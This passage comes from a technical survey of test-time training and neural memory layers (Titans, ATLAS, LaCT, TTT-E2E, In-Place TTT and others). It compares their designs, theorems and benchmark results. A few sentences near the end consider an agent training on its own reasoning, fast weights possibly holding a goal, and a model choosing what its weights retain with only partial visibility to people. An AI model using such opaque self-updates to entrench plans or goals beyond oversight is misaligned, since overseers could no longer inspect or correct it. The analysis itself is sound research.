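| Memory as gate | 25.70 | 96.70 |
| Memory as layer | 25.91 | 96.91 |

Forgetting and momentum both improve performance, especially on long texts. Replacing the network with a single matrix hurts long-text performance at least as much as removing either one, which supports the side that is more optimistic about using a network as the memory. Removing the short convolution, a simple component that mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the memory, raises perplexity almost as much. Unlike the experiments by Cai and colleagues, these don't include a version with all writes to the memory blocked, so they can't separate the effect of the writes from that of the trained starting weights.

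### What a reimplementation found

Behrouz and colleagues said that they would release their code soon. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, found no public code and built their own version from the original paper's description. That description omitted the number of attention heads and layers. It also left some design choices unclear, for example whether a model with memory as context should make its predictions from every segment or only the last, and whether such blocks can be stacked. Di Nepi and colleagues tried several plausible readings of the unclear parts.

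Their tests were much smaller than the originals, using sequences of 128 to 512 tokens, typically split into chunks of 32 to 128. The memory helped fairly consistently. When the model had to fill in missing words in news articles, removing the memory lowered its accuracy from 5.5 to 5.2 per cent. In film recommendation, adding the memory raised a standard ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44.

The complete model did not clearly beat established ones. An ordinary Transformer scored 5.6 per cent on the missing words, and a standard recommendation model did slightly better on films. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute this to the division into chunks, which cuts attention off from most of the sequence and leaves the memory to compensate. In forecasting the temperatures of electrical transformers, the memory alone narrowly beat two established methods, but its error was 0.49, against 0.42 in the original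 paper. They did not run the needle tests or BABILong, so they did not test the most impressive claims about Titans.

Their last experiment bears most directly on memories that never reset. They froze everything except the memory and let it keep learning from news articles through its key-value loss. After 50 passes the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that they slowly got worse. One explanation they offer is that the memory changed while the frozen matrices that produce keys and values did not, so the rest of the model could not use what the memory had learned. The model was small, and its training had probably not prepared it for a memory that ran for so long. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect a Titans memory to keep improving if an operator leaves it running.

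*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports another gap between storing and retrieving. A very small Titans model learned sets of 10, 25 and 50 facts until its training error showed that it had stored all of them. It then got 0 to 40 per cent right when it had to produce the facts freely, and 45 to 85 per cent right on multiple-choice questions. The exact numbers mean little because the test was tiny and the paper promotes a rival method, which keeps each fact as a separate record. Interference between stored items would explain the pattern, as it would in Waide and Lieck's experiments.

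### MIRAS and ATLAS

Google researchers followed Titans with a general framework called MIRAS. *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory by four choices: the structure that stores the data, the objective for updates, the rule for keeping old contents, and the algorithm that makes the updates. Titans combines a multi-layer network, squared error, a penalty on large weights, and gradient descent with momentum. Linear attention, DeltaNet and ordinary attention also fit this framework. Nearly all designs at the time used one of two objectives, squared error or plain similarity.

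The framework leads to alternative rules for the memory. Squared error reacts strongly to outliers, so one typo can cause a large write. The Yaad variant uses a loss that limits the effect of very large errors. Moneta changes how the memory measures both errors and its own size, and Memora forces the memory's weights to behave like probabilities. These changes don't necessarily improve the memory. At 760 million parameters, Memora had a higher (worse) perplexity than Titans, 22.3 against 20.0, and almost the same average score on the language tests.

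MIRAS also replaces the term "forgetting gate" with "retention gate", on the grounds that the memory never erases anything and merely fails to retain it. Human memories, too, can be inaccessible without being gone. The distinction matters little in practice for a write that has shrunk to 0.005 per cent of its size, because numerical precision is limited and rounding will eventually remove it.

Titans computes each new gradient from the latest token alone, although momentum carries older gradients forward. *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes it from all the tokens in a recent window, so updates keep correcting the memory's errors on pairs it has just stored. In the earlier example with two overlapping keys, a window that held both pairs would let each update reduce the error on both. A separate gate for each token in the window can exclude irrelevant ones. The drawback is that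 the layer has to keep the window's keys and values.

ATLAS also increases the memory's capacity by lengthening its keys, since the capacity of a matrix depends on key length. It adds products of each key's entries, so the key (a, b) becomes (1, a, b, a², ab, b²). Finally, ATLAS replaces plain gradient descent with Muon, which LaCT also uses.

On BABILong, ATLAS and Titans perform about equally up to 1 million tokens. At 10 million, Titans' score drops while ATLAS stays above 80 per cent, again after training on the benchmark. ATLAS's gains over Titans are small at ordinary lengths. On one needle test with 16,000 tokens, ATLAS without attention scored 84 per cent and Titans 80. In the same paper, a Titans model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, had a perplexity of 15.6 on Wikipedia articles, against 16.4 for Gated DeltaNet and 15.0 for ATLAS.

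### Whether any released model uses it

No released model appears to be publicly documented as using the Titans memory. Google's December 2025 blog post presents Titans and MIRAS as research and names no product that contains them. A commercial model could still use the memory without public documentation, because companies often don't publish the details of their models. Google's researchers have continued the work with Hope, which builds on a self-modifying version of Titans. Outside researchers such as Waide and Lieck rely on a third-party implementation.

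A similar update rule, Gated DeltaNet, is already widely used. If the Titans memory is a single matrix and η is always 0, the two rules are almost the same. They differ only in that Titans measures a token's surprise before fading the old contents, while Gated DeltaNet measures it afterwards. Released models therefore already use the gated write that corrects old entries, but as far as public documents show, they do not use momentum or the deeper memory network.

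## Whether test-time training stores memories or only mixes its inputs

Designers of test-time training layers usually describe the inner loop as learning from the text so far. A simpler description of the same arithmetic is that each output is a weighted mixture of what earlier tokens contributed. Which description we use affects what we should expect to find in the fast weights after a long conversation.

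### One calculation, two descriptions

Sun and colleagues proved two equivalences in 2024. The first is about the simplest possible layer. Its inner model is a plain matrix, f(k; W) = Wk, which starts at zero. The step size is 1/2, and the layer computes every gradient at the starting matrix W₀ (batch gradient descent). The proof takes three lines:

1. At W₀ = 0, the gradient of ‖Wkₛ − vₛ‖² is −2vₛkₛᵀ.
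2. One step of size 1/2 for each token up to t therefore gives Wₜ = Σ vₛkₛᵀ.
3. Reading with the query gives zₜ = Wₜqₜ = Σ vₛ(kₛ · qₜ), which is linear attention.

The second equivalence replaces the matrix with a kernel estimator, a method of prediction that has no weights to train. It keeps all its examples and averages their values, counting an example more heavily if its key is close to the query:

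f(q) = Σ exp(kₛ · q) vₛ / Σ exp(kₛ · q)

This is ordinary attention, softmax included.

Storing and mixing are compatible under the theorems. The matrix in line 2 is a store in the ordinary sense, and the layer reads it in line 3. Designers added inner networks and better optimisers so that layers would memorise their pairs more accurately, but it is still an open question whether these more elaborate layers work that way.

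### Four awkward results

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, argue that test-time training layers only mix their inputs and don't store memories. They ran most of their experiments on LaCT, the large-chunk design, in a language model with 760 million parameters and a smaller model that generates new views of a scene from two photographs. They also used ViTTT, an image classifier with test-time training layers.

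In the first experiment, giving trained models extra gradient steps at inference lowered the inner loss, so the fast weights fitted the key-value pairs better, but the models did steadily worse at their tasks.

Next they retrained each model from scratch with gradient ascent in the inner loop, so that every write worsened the fit to the current pair. In a third experiment they kept the original writes but read the memory with each token's key instead of its query.

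| Version | Language: perplexity (lower is better) | New views: image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Classification: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

Neither change substantially hurt performance, and both slightly improved the language model. Finally, a plot of the view-drawing model's keys and queries showed that the two occupied different regions in every layer. The network therefore receives queries unlike the keys it was trained on, which would be odd if it were looking up stored values.

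### Why an inner network still gives a kind of linear attention

Their explanation is a theorem that extends the first equivalence to inner networks. Suppose that the network ends in a plain matrix W with no added constant, so f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ stands for all the earlier layers. The gradient for W is always a product of two vectors: the gradient at the output and the features φ(k). Each write therefore adds a term gᵢφᵢ₋₁(kᵢ)ᵀ to W, where gᵢ is the step size times the direction that reduces the error at the output. After t tokens, the layer's output is

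zₜ = W₀φₜ(qₜ) + Σ gᵢ (φᵢ₋₁(kᵢ) · φₜ(qₜ))

This has the form of linear attention, with φᵢ₋₁(kᵢ) as the key, gᵢ as the value and φₜ(qₜ) as the query. Adding momentum only multiplies each gᵢ by another number.

On this account, the awkward results are unsurprising. Gradient ascent flips the sign of g, which the outer loop can learn to undo. Extra steps at inference change the formula that the rest of the model was trained with. Keys and queries don't need to be similar because they go into different parts of the formula. A key can also replace a query because the layer computes its features with different weights when it writes and when it reads.

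The theorem is correct, but "linear attention" is a loose name for the result. In ordinary linear attention, a token's key and value don't depend on what the layer has already written. Here, φ changes with every write. With squared error, gᵢ is also proportional to the value minus what the memory already returned, so in the earlier example with two overlapping keys, the layer wrote (1, −0.6) for the second token, whose value was (1, 0). Loo and colleagues also note that the formula isn't limited to models that keep their features frozen.

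The theorem also doesn't cover TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP, because they rescale the output after the last matrix, although their writes to that matrix have the same form. Liu and colleagues studied only key-value binding, so their result doesn't cover end-to-end test-time training, whose inner loop predicts the next token.

### How much the results rule out

The ascent experiment is probably the weakest evidence against storage, although it sounds the most damaging. LaCT and ViTTT both use a loss that falls as the dot product of f(k) and v rises. Gradient ascent on this loss for the pair (k, v) changes the weights exactly as gradient descent for (k, −v) would. The retrained memory therefore still stores each token's content under its key, but with the sign flipped.

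Squared error behaves differently. Suppose a matrix memory receives the same key and value v three times, with a key of length 1 and a step size of 1/2. With gradient descent, the memory returns v after the first write and then stops changing, while with gradient ascent it returns −v, then −3v, then −7v. So the result may not carry over to DeltaNet or Titans, whose writes correct old contents. Liu and colleagues expect their findings to extend to Titans and ATLAS, but are waiting for code for those models before testing this.

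Replacing queries with keys is less disruptive in LaCT's language model than in ordinary attention, where it would make each token match itself best. In LaCT's language model, a token reads the fast weights from before its own chunk, which don't yet include its own key-value pair. Reading with the key still returns what the layer wrote under similar keys.

There is separate evidence that a mismatch with training is enough to cause the damage seen with extra gradient steps. In the method of Loo and colleagues, more rounds of refinement bring the estimated writes closer to those of token-by-token learning. Yet when they raised the number of rounds from 2 to 10 in a finished model with 1.3 billion parameters, its score on SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages, fell from 62.8 to 44.4. The score of a model trained with varying numbers of rounds fell only from 63.6 to 61.9. The first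 model's slow weights had adapted to a particular inaccurate inner loop, so they worked less well with a more accurate one.

A larger problem is that perplexity barely reflects what such a memory recalls. The LaCT language model also has sliding-window attention, which handles most of the prediction and which these experiments did not change. In the smaller model by Cai and colleagues, blocking every write raised the error by only 0.008 nats per token. At a perplexity of 16.4, that would be a rise of about 0.13, which is less than the differences in the table above. Loo and colleagues show the problem more clearly. When they simplified how the hidden layer of their memory combines its estimated writes, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 25.5 to 25.6, while accuracy at finding hidden items in 4,000 tokens fell from 32.6 to 7.2 per cent. Liu and colleagues report no such recall tests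 for their altered language models.

The view-drawing results are harder to dismiss, because a model can't draw a room from a new angle without information from the photographs. That information likely reached the model through the fast weights, and it did so under gradient ascent as well as gradient descent. The fast weights therefore evidently hold something about their inputs, and this doesn't depend on the inner loop getting better at its stated task.

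### Which parts of the inner loop earn their place

Liu and colleagues then removed LaCT's components one after another until only linear attention was left. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it. The speeds are for the test-time training layer alone, in the fastest form available.

| Version | Perplexity at 32,000 tokens | Million tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Original LaCT | 16.43 | 4.3 |
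| update only the last matrix | 15.93 | 10.6 |
| no rescaling of the weights | 16.31 | 30.2 |
| one matrix in place of the network | 16.23 | 49.7 |
| no step size for each token | 16.12 | 54.0 |
| no momentum | 15.97 | 57.3 |
| no Muon (plain linear attention) | 16.80 | 124.6 |

The best version updates only the last matrix. It leads linear attention by 0.87, a figure the published summary wrongly gives for the full model. The original LaCT leads by 0.37. Much of the speed comes from the third row onwards, where the features stay fixed and the writes add up, so the hardware can sum them in parallel. This parallel form made training as a whole only 1.19 times faster, because other parts of the model also take time.

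In language modeling, Muon is the component that clearly matters, and it fits the theorem least well. It transforms the combined update from each chunk, so the output is no longer a simple sum over tokens. An inner network did help the view-synthesis model slightly.

The table can be reconciled with the 2024 experiments, in which additions to linear attention helped a great deal. The largest gain in those experiments came from smaller batches, which let writes correct for earlier ones. LaCT with a matrix memory makes no such corrections, so removing parts from it can't show how much the corrections help. The two sets of experiments are compatible if taking account of what is already stored when writing helps most, more than the depth of the inner network.

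### Whether a deeper memory helps

Loo and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for using a network as the memory. Their memory uses squared error and needs no attention window. With 340 million parameters, their model reached a perplexity of 25.5 on Wikipedia articles, against 26.6 for Gated DeltaNet. At 1.3 billion parameters, the perplexities were 15.2 and 15.8. Their model also scored higher on SWDE, by 41.9 to 32.5 at the smaller size and 62.8 to 59.0 at the larger.

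The comparison with Gated DeltaNet has limitations. The new memory is twice as large, with two matrices instead of one, and is slower to train. Each configuration had only one training run. The "deep" memory has a single hidden layer; the method allows more, but the experiments didn't test them. On texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, the standard 1.3-billion-parameter model found fewer hidden items than Gated DeltaNet, though the version trained with varying rounds found more.

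Small artificial tasks give a better idea of what the hidden layer contributes. In one, a model reads zeros and ones and must output at every position whether the number of ones so far is odd. On sequences of 256 digits, Gated DeltaNet got 63 per cent right, while the network memory got 98 per cent with two rounds of refinement and 100 per cent with five. Without refinement, the network memory's accuracy fell to chance. Some other linear designs can solve this task, so the result doesn't prove that a network is necessary. In a storage test, both memories could recall 32 key-value pairs, but neither could recall 64.

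The hidden layer therefore seems to add more computing ability than storage capacity. A running count of odd and even is a result that the layer updates as it processes inputs, so neither description at the start of this section, storing inputs or mixing them, fits it well.

### The inner objective as a guide to the contents

The stated inner objective is therefore a poor guide to what a state holds. The ascent-trained LaCT would seem to have stored nothing useful if judged by its inner loss, yet it predicts text as well as the original. Extra inner steps improve the inner loss but make the model worse. The meaning of W's contents depends on how the slow weights learned to use them. Finding out whether W holds a particular fact therefore requires testing for that fact with methods that don't assume W stores key-value pairs.

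### Delta-rule memories in released models

These questions already apply to models in wide use. Besides the Qwen models, the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot AI contain a simple relative of the same memory. The company's technical report, *Kimi Linear*, introduces a layer called Kimi Delta Attention and describes it as an extension of Gated DeltaNet with finer control over forgetting. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) writes out the rule, which in the notation used here is

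Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁Dₜ + βₜ(vₜ − Wₜ₋₁Dₜkₜ)kₜᵀ

The layer first fades the old contents, then takes one gradient step of size β on the squared error. D holds a separate fading factor for each entry of the key. If W stores (3, 5) under (1, 0) and (2, 7) under (0, 1), factors of 1 and 0.5 leave (3, 5) unchanged and halve (2, 7) to (1, 3.5). The single forgetting gate in Titans can't do this. When all the factors are equal, the update rule is the same as Gated DeltaNet's. The layer has no inner network, so its features can't change as the model reads.

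Kimi (2026) confirms that this layer is part of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of 1 million tokens. Kimi also says the layer complicated prefix caching, a common way to save computation when many requests begin with the same long text. The software stores the model's state after that text and loads it for the next request. Kimi wrote a version that works with the new layer and reports that more than 90 per cent of input in coding work comes from the cache.

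For a delta-rule layer, a prefix cache stores snapshots of the fast weights W, so saving and reloading fast weights is already routine. This doesn't carry anything between unrelated conversations, because the cache reuses a snapshot only when a new request starts with the same text, and the model would have computed the same W from that text anyway.

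## Training a model's own feed-forward layers on what it reads

The test-time training layers and neural memories described so far are separate modules, so a bad update to them leaves most of the model's trained knowledge intact. Two newer designs instead update the feed-forward layers that every Transformer already has. These layers follow the attention layer in each block and process each token separately. They contain a large share of the model's weights and much of what it learned in training, so they offer far more room for a memory, but storing new material in them can interfere with old knowledge.

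### Learning by predicting the next token

Tandon and colleagues call their design TTT-E2E, short for end-to-end test-time training. Its inner loop does not use key-value binding. Instead, the model predicts each token of its context from the tokens before it, as in ordinary training, and takes one gradient step for every batch of about 1,000 tokens:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average of ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁) over the tokens t in batch i)

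Here ℓₜ is the error on token t, η is the step size, and Wᵢ denotes the fast weights after batch i. A document of 128,000 tokens requires 128 such updates.

As in LaCT, the model reads each batch before updating its weights on it. Sliding-window attention, in this case over the latest 8,000 tokens, lets the model use earlier tokens in the batch that its weights don't yet reflect. The window has to be at least as long as a batch, or some tokens would leave it before the model had trained on them.

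Tandon and colleagues froze the attention layers because updating them made the outer loop unstable. They also updated only the last quarter of the blocks, since gradients travel back from the model's output and each extra block adds computation. In a model with 24 blocks and 760 million parameters, updating only the last one or three blocks provided too little storage, and the model fell behind full attention as texts grew longer. Updating six blocks let it keep up, and updating twelve worked about as well.

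Each updated block also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, which Tandon and colleagues describe as "safe" storage for trained knowledge. To offset the extra parameters, they made the feed-forward layers narrower throughout the model. Updates at inference can't erase what the fixed layer stores, but they can still change the model's behaviour, because the updated layer's output also reaches the rest of the model.

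Changing the objective from key-value binding to next-token prediction accounts for most of the improvement over earlier designs. At 760 million parameters and 8,000 tokens of context, a model with attention alone had an error of 2.827 nats per token. Adding a simplified key-value binding memory reduced the error to 2.819, and switching that memory to next-token prediction reduced it to 2.806. The final design has fewer but larger fast-weight layers, with 88 million values in total instead of 18 million. Its error was almost the same, at 2.805, but it processed text twice as fast.

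### Starting weights that expect to change

Ordinary training looks for weights W₀ that predict well if they never change. That is the wrong target for a model whose weights will change after the first 1,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues instead minimise the error that the model makes while it is learning:

L(W₀) = average of ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁) over all tokens t, where i is the batch that contains t

Training runs the whole inner loop on each sequence, predicting each new batch with the weights produced by earlier batches, and then adjusts the starting weights W₀ to reduce the total error. Suppose two sets of starting weights predict the first page of a novel equally well. A gradient step from the first set mostly memorises the wording of that page, while the same step from the second picks up the narrator's style and improves the predictions for page two. The two sets would score equally on a measure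 that ignored these updates, but the second has a lower total error because that total includes predictions made after the update.

Training takes a lot of computation because each Wᵢ₋₁ already contains gradients, so the outer loop has to compute gradients of gradients. At 8,000 tokens, the length used for most training, it was 3.4 times slower than training a Transformer with full attention, although it was 1.2 times faster at 128,000. Tandon and colleagues suggest starting from an ordinary trained Transformer to save time, but they have not tested this.

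### Good predictions, poor recall

The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. With 128,000 tokens of context, TTT-E2E predicted the text of books slightly better than a Transformer with full attention and read its input 2.7 times faster. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a blog post about the method, reports a 35-fold speedup at 2 million tokens. A model with the same attention window but no updates predicted worst of the designs tested at 128,000 tokens, so learning from the text improves prediction considerably.

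Most of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention comes from the early part of the text, including the first 1,000 tokens, before the model has made a single update. At that point, the two models do essentially the same computation with different trained weights, so the starting weights account for most of the lead. Tandon and colleagues suggest that TTT-E2E's starting weights do better early on because they only have to suit the first batch, while full attention's weights have to suit every token to come. Near the end of the text, the two models perform almost equally well, so the updates let a model with a short window keep up with one that attends to the whole text.

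If a method helps a model learn more from the context, its advantage would normally grow as the context gets longer. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, using a different method that pauses at intervals to reprocess recent text and improve the KV cache. Their models predicted text less accurately than an ordinary Transformer in the first stretch, then overtook it, and their lead widened with each pause.

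TTT-E2E is much worse at finding specific details. The pass-key test is a needle test in which the hidden item is a number. The table gives the share of correct answers, next to the share of the text that fits in the attention window:

| Length of text (tokens) | Share inside the window | Full attention | Window only | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
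| 32,000 | 25% | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

TTT-E2E finds the number about as often as the number is inside the window. The updated weights don't seem to help once the number has left the window.

This is expected of a memory that keeps the gist of a text and loses the details. A pass-key takes up a few tokens in a batch of 1,000, so it contributes little to the average gradient. Remembering it also doesn't improve any prediction until someone asks for it, whereas knowing the subject, vocabulary and style helps throughout the text. Saka's experiments with dynamic evaluation had the same outcome. Those models had no outer loop to prepare them for updates, but TTT-E2E has one and still doesn't recall the pass-key.

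Fast weights can store such details in other designs. The models in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* found hidden numbers in inputs far longer than those they were trained on. The next-token objective can't be the whole explanation either, because the key-value binding model in Tandon and colleagues' comparison scored only 0.01 at 128,000 tokens. All the models in that comparison were trained on web pages and books, which may do little to teach this kind of recall.

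NVIDIA compares test-time training to changing a person's brain, and retrieval from stored text to looking something up in a notepad, which remains useful when details matter. A goal is more like gist than a pass-key because it affects many outputs slightly, so failing the pass-key test is not evidence that these weights couldn't hold a goal.

### Training on its own output

TTT-E2E trains on the text it writes as well as the text it reads. Once the model has generated enough tokens to fill a batch, it takes a gradient step on them and continues with the new weights. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning would automatically take about 20 gradient steps on that reasoning during the episode.

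It isn't obvious what a model learns from training on its own text. If the software draws each token exactly from the model's predicted probabilities, the gradient averages to zero over all the texts the model could have written. But each run produces only one text, and training on it makes the choices in that text more likely. If the model settled on a poor plan early, training could make that plan harder to abandon. Software also often excludes the least likely tokens, so even on average, training reinforces what the model already favoured.

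The only test so far is small. Tandon and colleagues gave their models 8,000 tokens from a book and had them write another 8,000. The TTT-E2E continuations were easier for a separate model, Qwen3-8B, to predict than those from full attention, and the researchers read about 20 samples and considered them reasonable. Text can be easy to predict because it is coherent or because it is bland, so this mainly shows that the model did not start producing nonsense. The models had no training in following instructions or in long reasoning, where self-training would matter most.

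Tandon and colleagues suggest that a model could also write text to train on, such as a filtered version of the current batch or a review of earlier ones. The model would then influence what its weights retain. Unlike the gates in Titans, this approach would also produce text that a person could read, although the text would not show exactly how the weights changed.

### Rewriting one matrix in place

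TTT-E2E models need their own compute-intensive training from the start. *In-Place Test-Time Training*, from researchers at ByteDance and Peking University, adds a memory to existing models. In Qwen3-4B, each feed-forward layer expands a token's vector from 2,560 numbers to 9,728 and then compresses it back to 2,560. Only the compressing matrix, called the down-projection, changes during the episode, and only in every sixth layer.

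The model processes text in chunks, with 512 to 1,024 tokens working best. It runs each chunk with the current matrix and then updates the matrix:

W ← W + η Σ vₜzₜᵀ

The key z is the expanded vector for token t. The value v is a learned mixture of nearby tokens that can include upcoming ones. In "Okafor's office is room 412", the write at "room" can store something like "412". When a similar z appears later, the layer's output shifts towards "412". If the layer instead stored each token under its own key, it would return "room", which is already the input.

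The paper proves, for a simplified case in which a key appears once and later reappears, that storing the next token raises the score of the correct answer by at least a fixed amount and barely changes the other scores. But the proof assumes that writes from unrelated tokens have no effect on average, so it leaves out the interference that affects most of these memories.

Because the rule is plain addition, a write does not correct for what the matrix already holds. Writes are therefore fast to compute in parallel. They are also easier to remove than delta-rule writes, because subtracting a chunk's contribution leaves no correction behind in that matrix. Some traces could remain in later layers, because a change in an early layer affects the keys they store.

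In this design, the software keeps the trained matrix, adds the running total of writes to it, and resets the matrix at the end of each document. Unlike TTT-E2E, the design has no second feed-forward layer to protect trained knowledge.

The researchers gave two copies of Qwen3-4B the same additional training on about 35 billion tokens, one with writes to its feed-forward layers and one without. On the RULER retrieval tests, the writes raised the score from 74.8 to 77.0 at 128,000 tokens and from 41.7 to 43.9 at 256,000, twice the longest training length. The largest gain, 4.4 points, was at 64,000 tokens, and at 4,000 the score fell by half a point. The effect was much larger in a model trained from scratch with only sliding-window attention, whose score at 8,000 tokens rose from 9.9 to 26.8.

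The Qwen3-4B result is hard to interpret because the published limit on the size of each write is so small. To keep the model stable, the researchers capped this size, measured as the square root of the sum of the write's squared entries, at 0.00001. Spread over the matrix's 25 million entries, that is a typical change of about two billionths, whereas weights in such models are usually around a hundredth. Even hundreds of these writes should make almost no difference. Either the published limit omits some rescaling, or most of the gain came from training with the writes and not from the writes made during the test. Testing the finished model with writing switched off would settle the question, but the paper does not report such a test.

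### What to write

Ouyang and colleagues' method, TTT-NTP, uses the same fast weights but bases the stored value on the vector that the same layer receives at the next position. This vector reflects the next token and everything before it. At "room", the layer would therefore store how the model represents "412" as Okafor's office number, not just the number itself.

They also replace the running sum at inference. The model first reads the whole prompt, then solves for a single change to the matrix, using at most the last 8,192 tokens:

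ΔW = (Y − WX)Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The columns of X are the keys and the columns of Y are the values to store. Y − WX is the current matrix's error, and the inverse at the end corrects for overlaps between the keys. The small constant λ prevents extreme changes. In the earlier example with two overlapping keys, this formula with λ close to zero gives the matrix that returns both values exactly. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 59.7 on RULER with the full formula and 12.6 without the inverse.

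Ouyang and colleagues compared the methods on four models, averaging RULER scores over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens:

| Model | As released | Extra training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

In-Place TTT did worse than the released model every time, but the writes are probably not the main reason. Extra training without writes lowered the scores of the three larger models by similar amounts. The training was also short, with 2 billion tokens for Qwen3-4B instead of 35 billion. The comparison with TTT-NTP isn't quite even, because TTT-NTP also has the better method of writing at inference. Still, the choice of what to store does seem to matter. In a separate experiment that changed only the stored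 value, the next-position vector scored 82.4 at 16,000 tokens, while mixtures of several positions scored between 69 and 73.

TTT-NTP writes to the matrix once, before the model starts to answer, and restores the original afterwards, so the model never trains on its own output. On standard tests of knowledge and common sense, average scores changed by at most about one point. Those tests used the model after its extra training but without a write from a long document, so they don't show whether such a write disturbs trained knowledge.

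### How strongly to write

In-Place TTT stores every chunk with the same strength, which works poorly when only a small part of a text matters. *Select-TTT* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested In-Place TTT on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about chat histories of around 115,000 tokens. Its weight updates raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B only from 33.4 to 33.6 per cent and lowered that of Qwen3-4B from 27.2 to 25.4 per cent.

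To find out why, they used the benchmark's labels to separate chunks that contain the answer from those that don't. Strengthening the writes for answer chunks raised Llama's accuracy to 37.8 per cent, while strengthening the writes for irrelevant chunks lowered it from 34.8 to 29.6 per cent. The proof for In-Place TTT assumes that unrelated writes are harmless on average, but they reduced accuracy in this test.

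A real system has no such labels, so Select-TTT estimates relevance from the user's question. At each position in a chunk, it measures how much probability the model's output layer gives to the words of the question. It averages the highest tenth of these scores and converts the result into a multiplier for that chunk's write. The multipliers average about 1 and cannot exceed 10.

The estimate is rough. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the top-ranked chunk contained part of the answer only 20 per cent of the time, and at least one of the top five did 58 per cent of the time. Even so, accuracy rose to 37.4 per cent for Llama and 28.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Without the limit on the multipliers, Llama's accuracy fell to 34.6 per cent.

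Select-TTT needs the question before it updates the model's weights. If a user asks about travel dates, the method strengthens the parts of the history that seem related to travel and weakens the rest. The resulting weights may be a poor record for a later question about a medical appointment. Wu and colleagues reset the weights between documents, so their tests don't measure how well weights updated for one question work for another.

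### The size of a saved state

The 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model has 88 million fast weights, about 12 per cent of its parameters. A snapshot that stores them at 16 bits each takes about 176 MB, as much as about 30,000 notes of 1,000 words at around 6 kB each.

The same calculation works for In-Place TTT, using the layer sizes that Wu and colleagues list. In each case, the fast weights are the down-projections of six layers:

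| Model | Values per matrix | Values in six matrices | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 × 9,728 ≈ 24.9 million | 149 million | 299 MB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 × 14,336 ≈ 58.7 million | 352 million | 705 MB |

The fast weights stay the same size however much the model reads, whereas a KV cache keeps growing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache needs about 131 kB per token, so it is larger than the fast weights after roughly 5,400 tokens and reaches 17 GB at 128,000. In-Place TTT normally keeps that cache as well, and TTT-E2E keeps the part for its attention window. Resuming an interrupted conversation exactly would require both the cache and the fast weights, but carrying only the learned changes into a new one would require just the fast weights. Storing one snapshot for each of a million users of the small TTT-E2E model would take 176 terabytes, which a large company could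 easily afford.

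## Hope and memories that update at several speeds

In the designs described so far, the fast weights change every few tokens or every few thousand, and all the other weights stay fixed after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats these two speeds as points on a wider range and proposes Hope, an architecture with several more speeds in between.

### One kind of write at different rates

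Their argument starts from ordinary training. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and let δ be the gradient of the model's error at the layer's output. One step of gradient descent is

W ← W − ηδxᵀ

The gradient update −ηδxᵀ has the same form as the fast-weight write vkᵀ, with x as the key and −ηδ as the value. Training stores the correction to a layer's output under each input, while linear attention stores each token's value under its key. In both cases, a fixed-size matrix absorbs a stream of pairs, which Behrouz and colleagues call compression. They sort the parts of a model by how often each updates. Feed-forward layers have an update rate of zero once pretraining ends. Attention has an infinite rate because it computes a fresh answer from all the stored tokens for every query. Fast weights fall in between. On this view, pretraining is in-context learning with the whole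 training set as the context.

The algebra is correct, but "the same kind of compression" describes attention loosely, because attention keeps every key and value and so compresses nothing. Pretraining also differs from linear attention in that the value it writes depends on W and on the whole model's error, rather than on the token alone.

### A memory that sets its own targets

Hope has two parts, and the first is a modified Titans memory. Small networks with fast weights replace most of the fixed matrices in Titans. One memory holds content, and four others produce the key k, the value v, the step size η and the retention α. Only the matrix that computes the query stays fixed. The outer loop trains the starting weights of all five memories.

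Each memory M also produces its own target, v̂ = M(v), which is whatever it currently returns when the layer feeds it the token's value. For a memory that is a plain matrix, the update is

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁(αI − ηkkᵀ) − η(Mₜ₋₁k − v̂)kᵀ

Here α is the share of its old contents that the layer keeps, so α = 1 keeps everything, whereas a forgetting gate of 1 in Titans erases everything. The term ηkkᵀ removes part of what M stored under the key k, and the last term moves M's output for k towards the target.

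Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, adapted this memory to images and worked through the matrix case. Substituting v̂ = Mv turns the update into a multiplication:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁(αI − η(2k − v)kᵀ)

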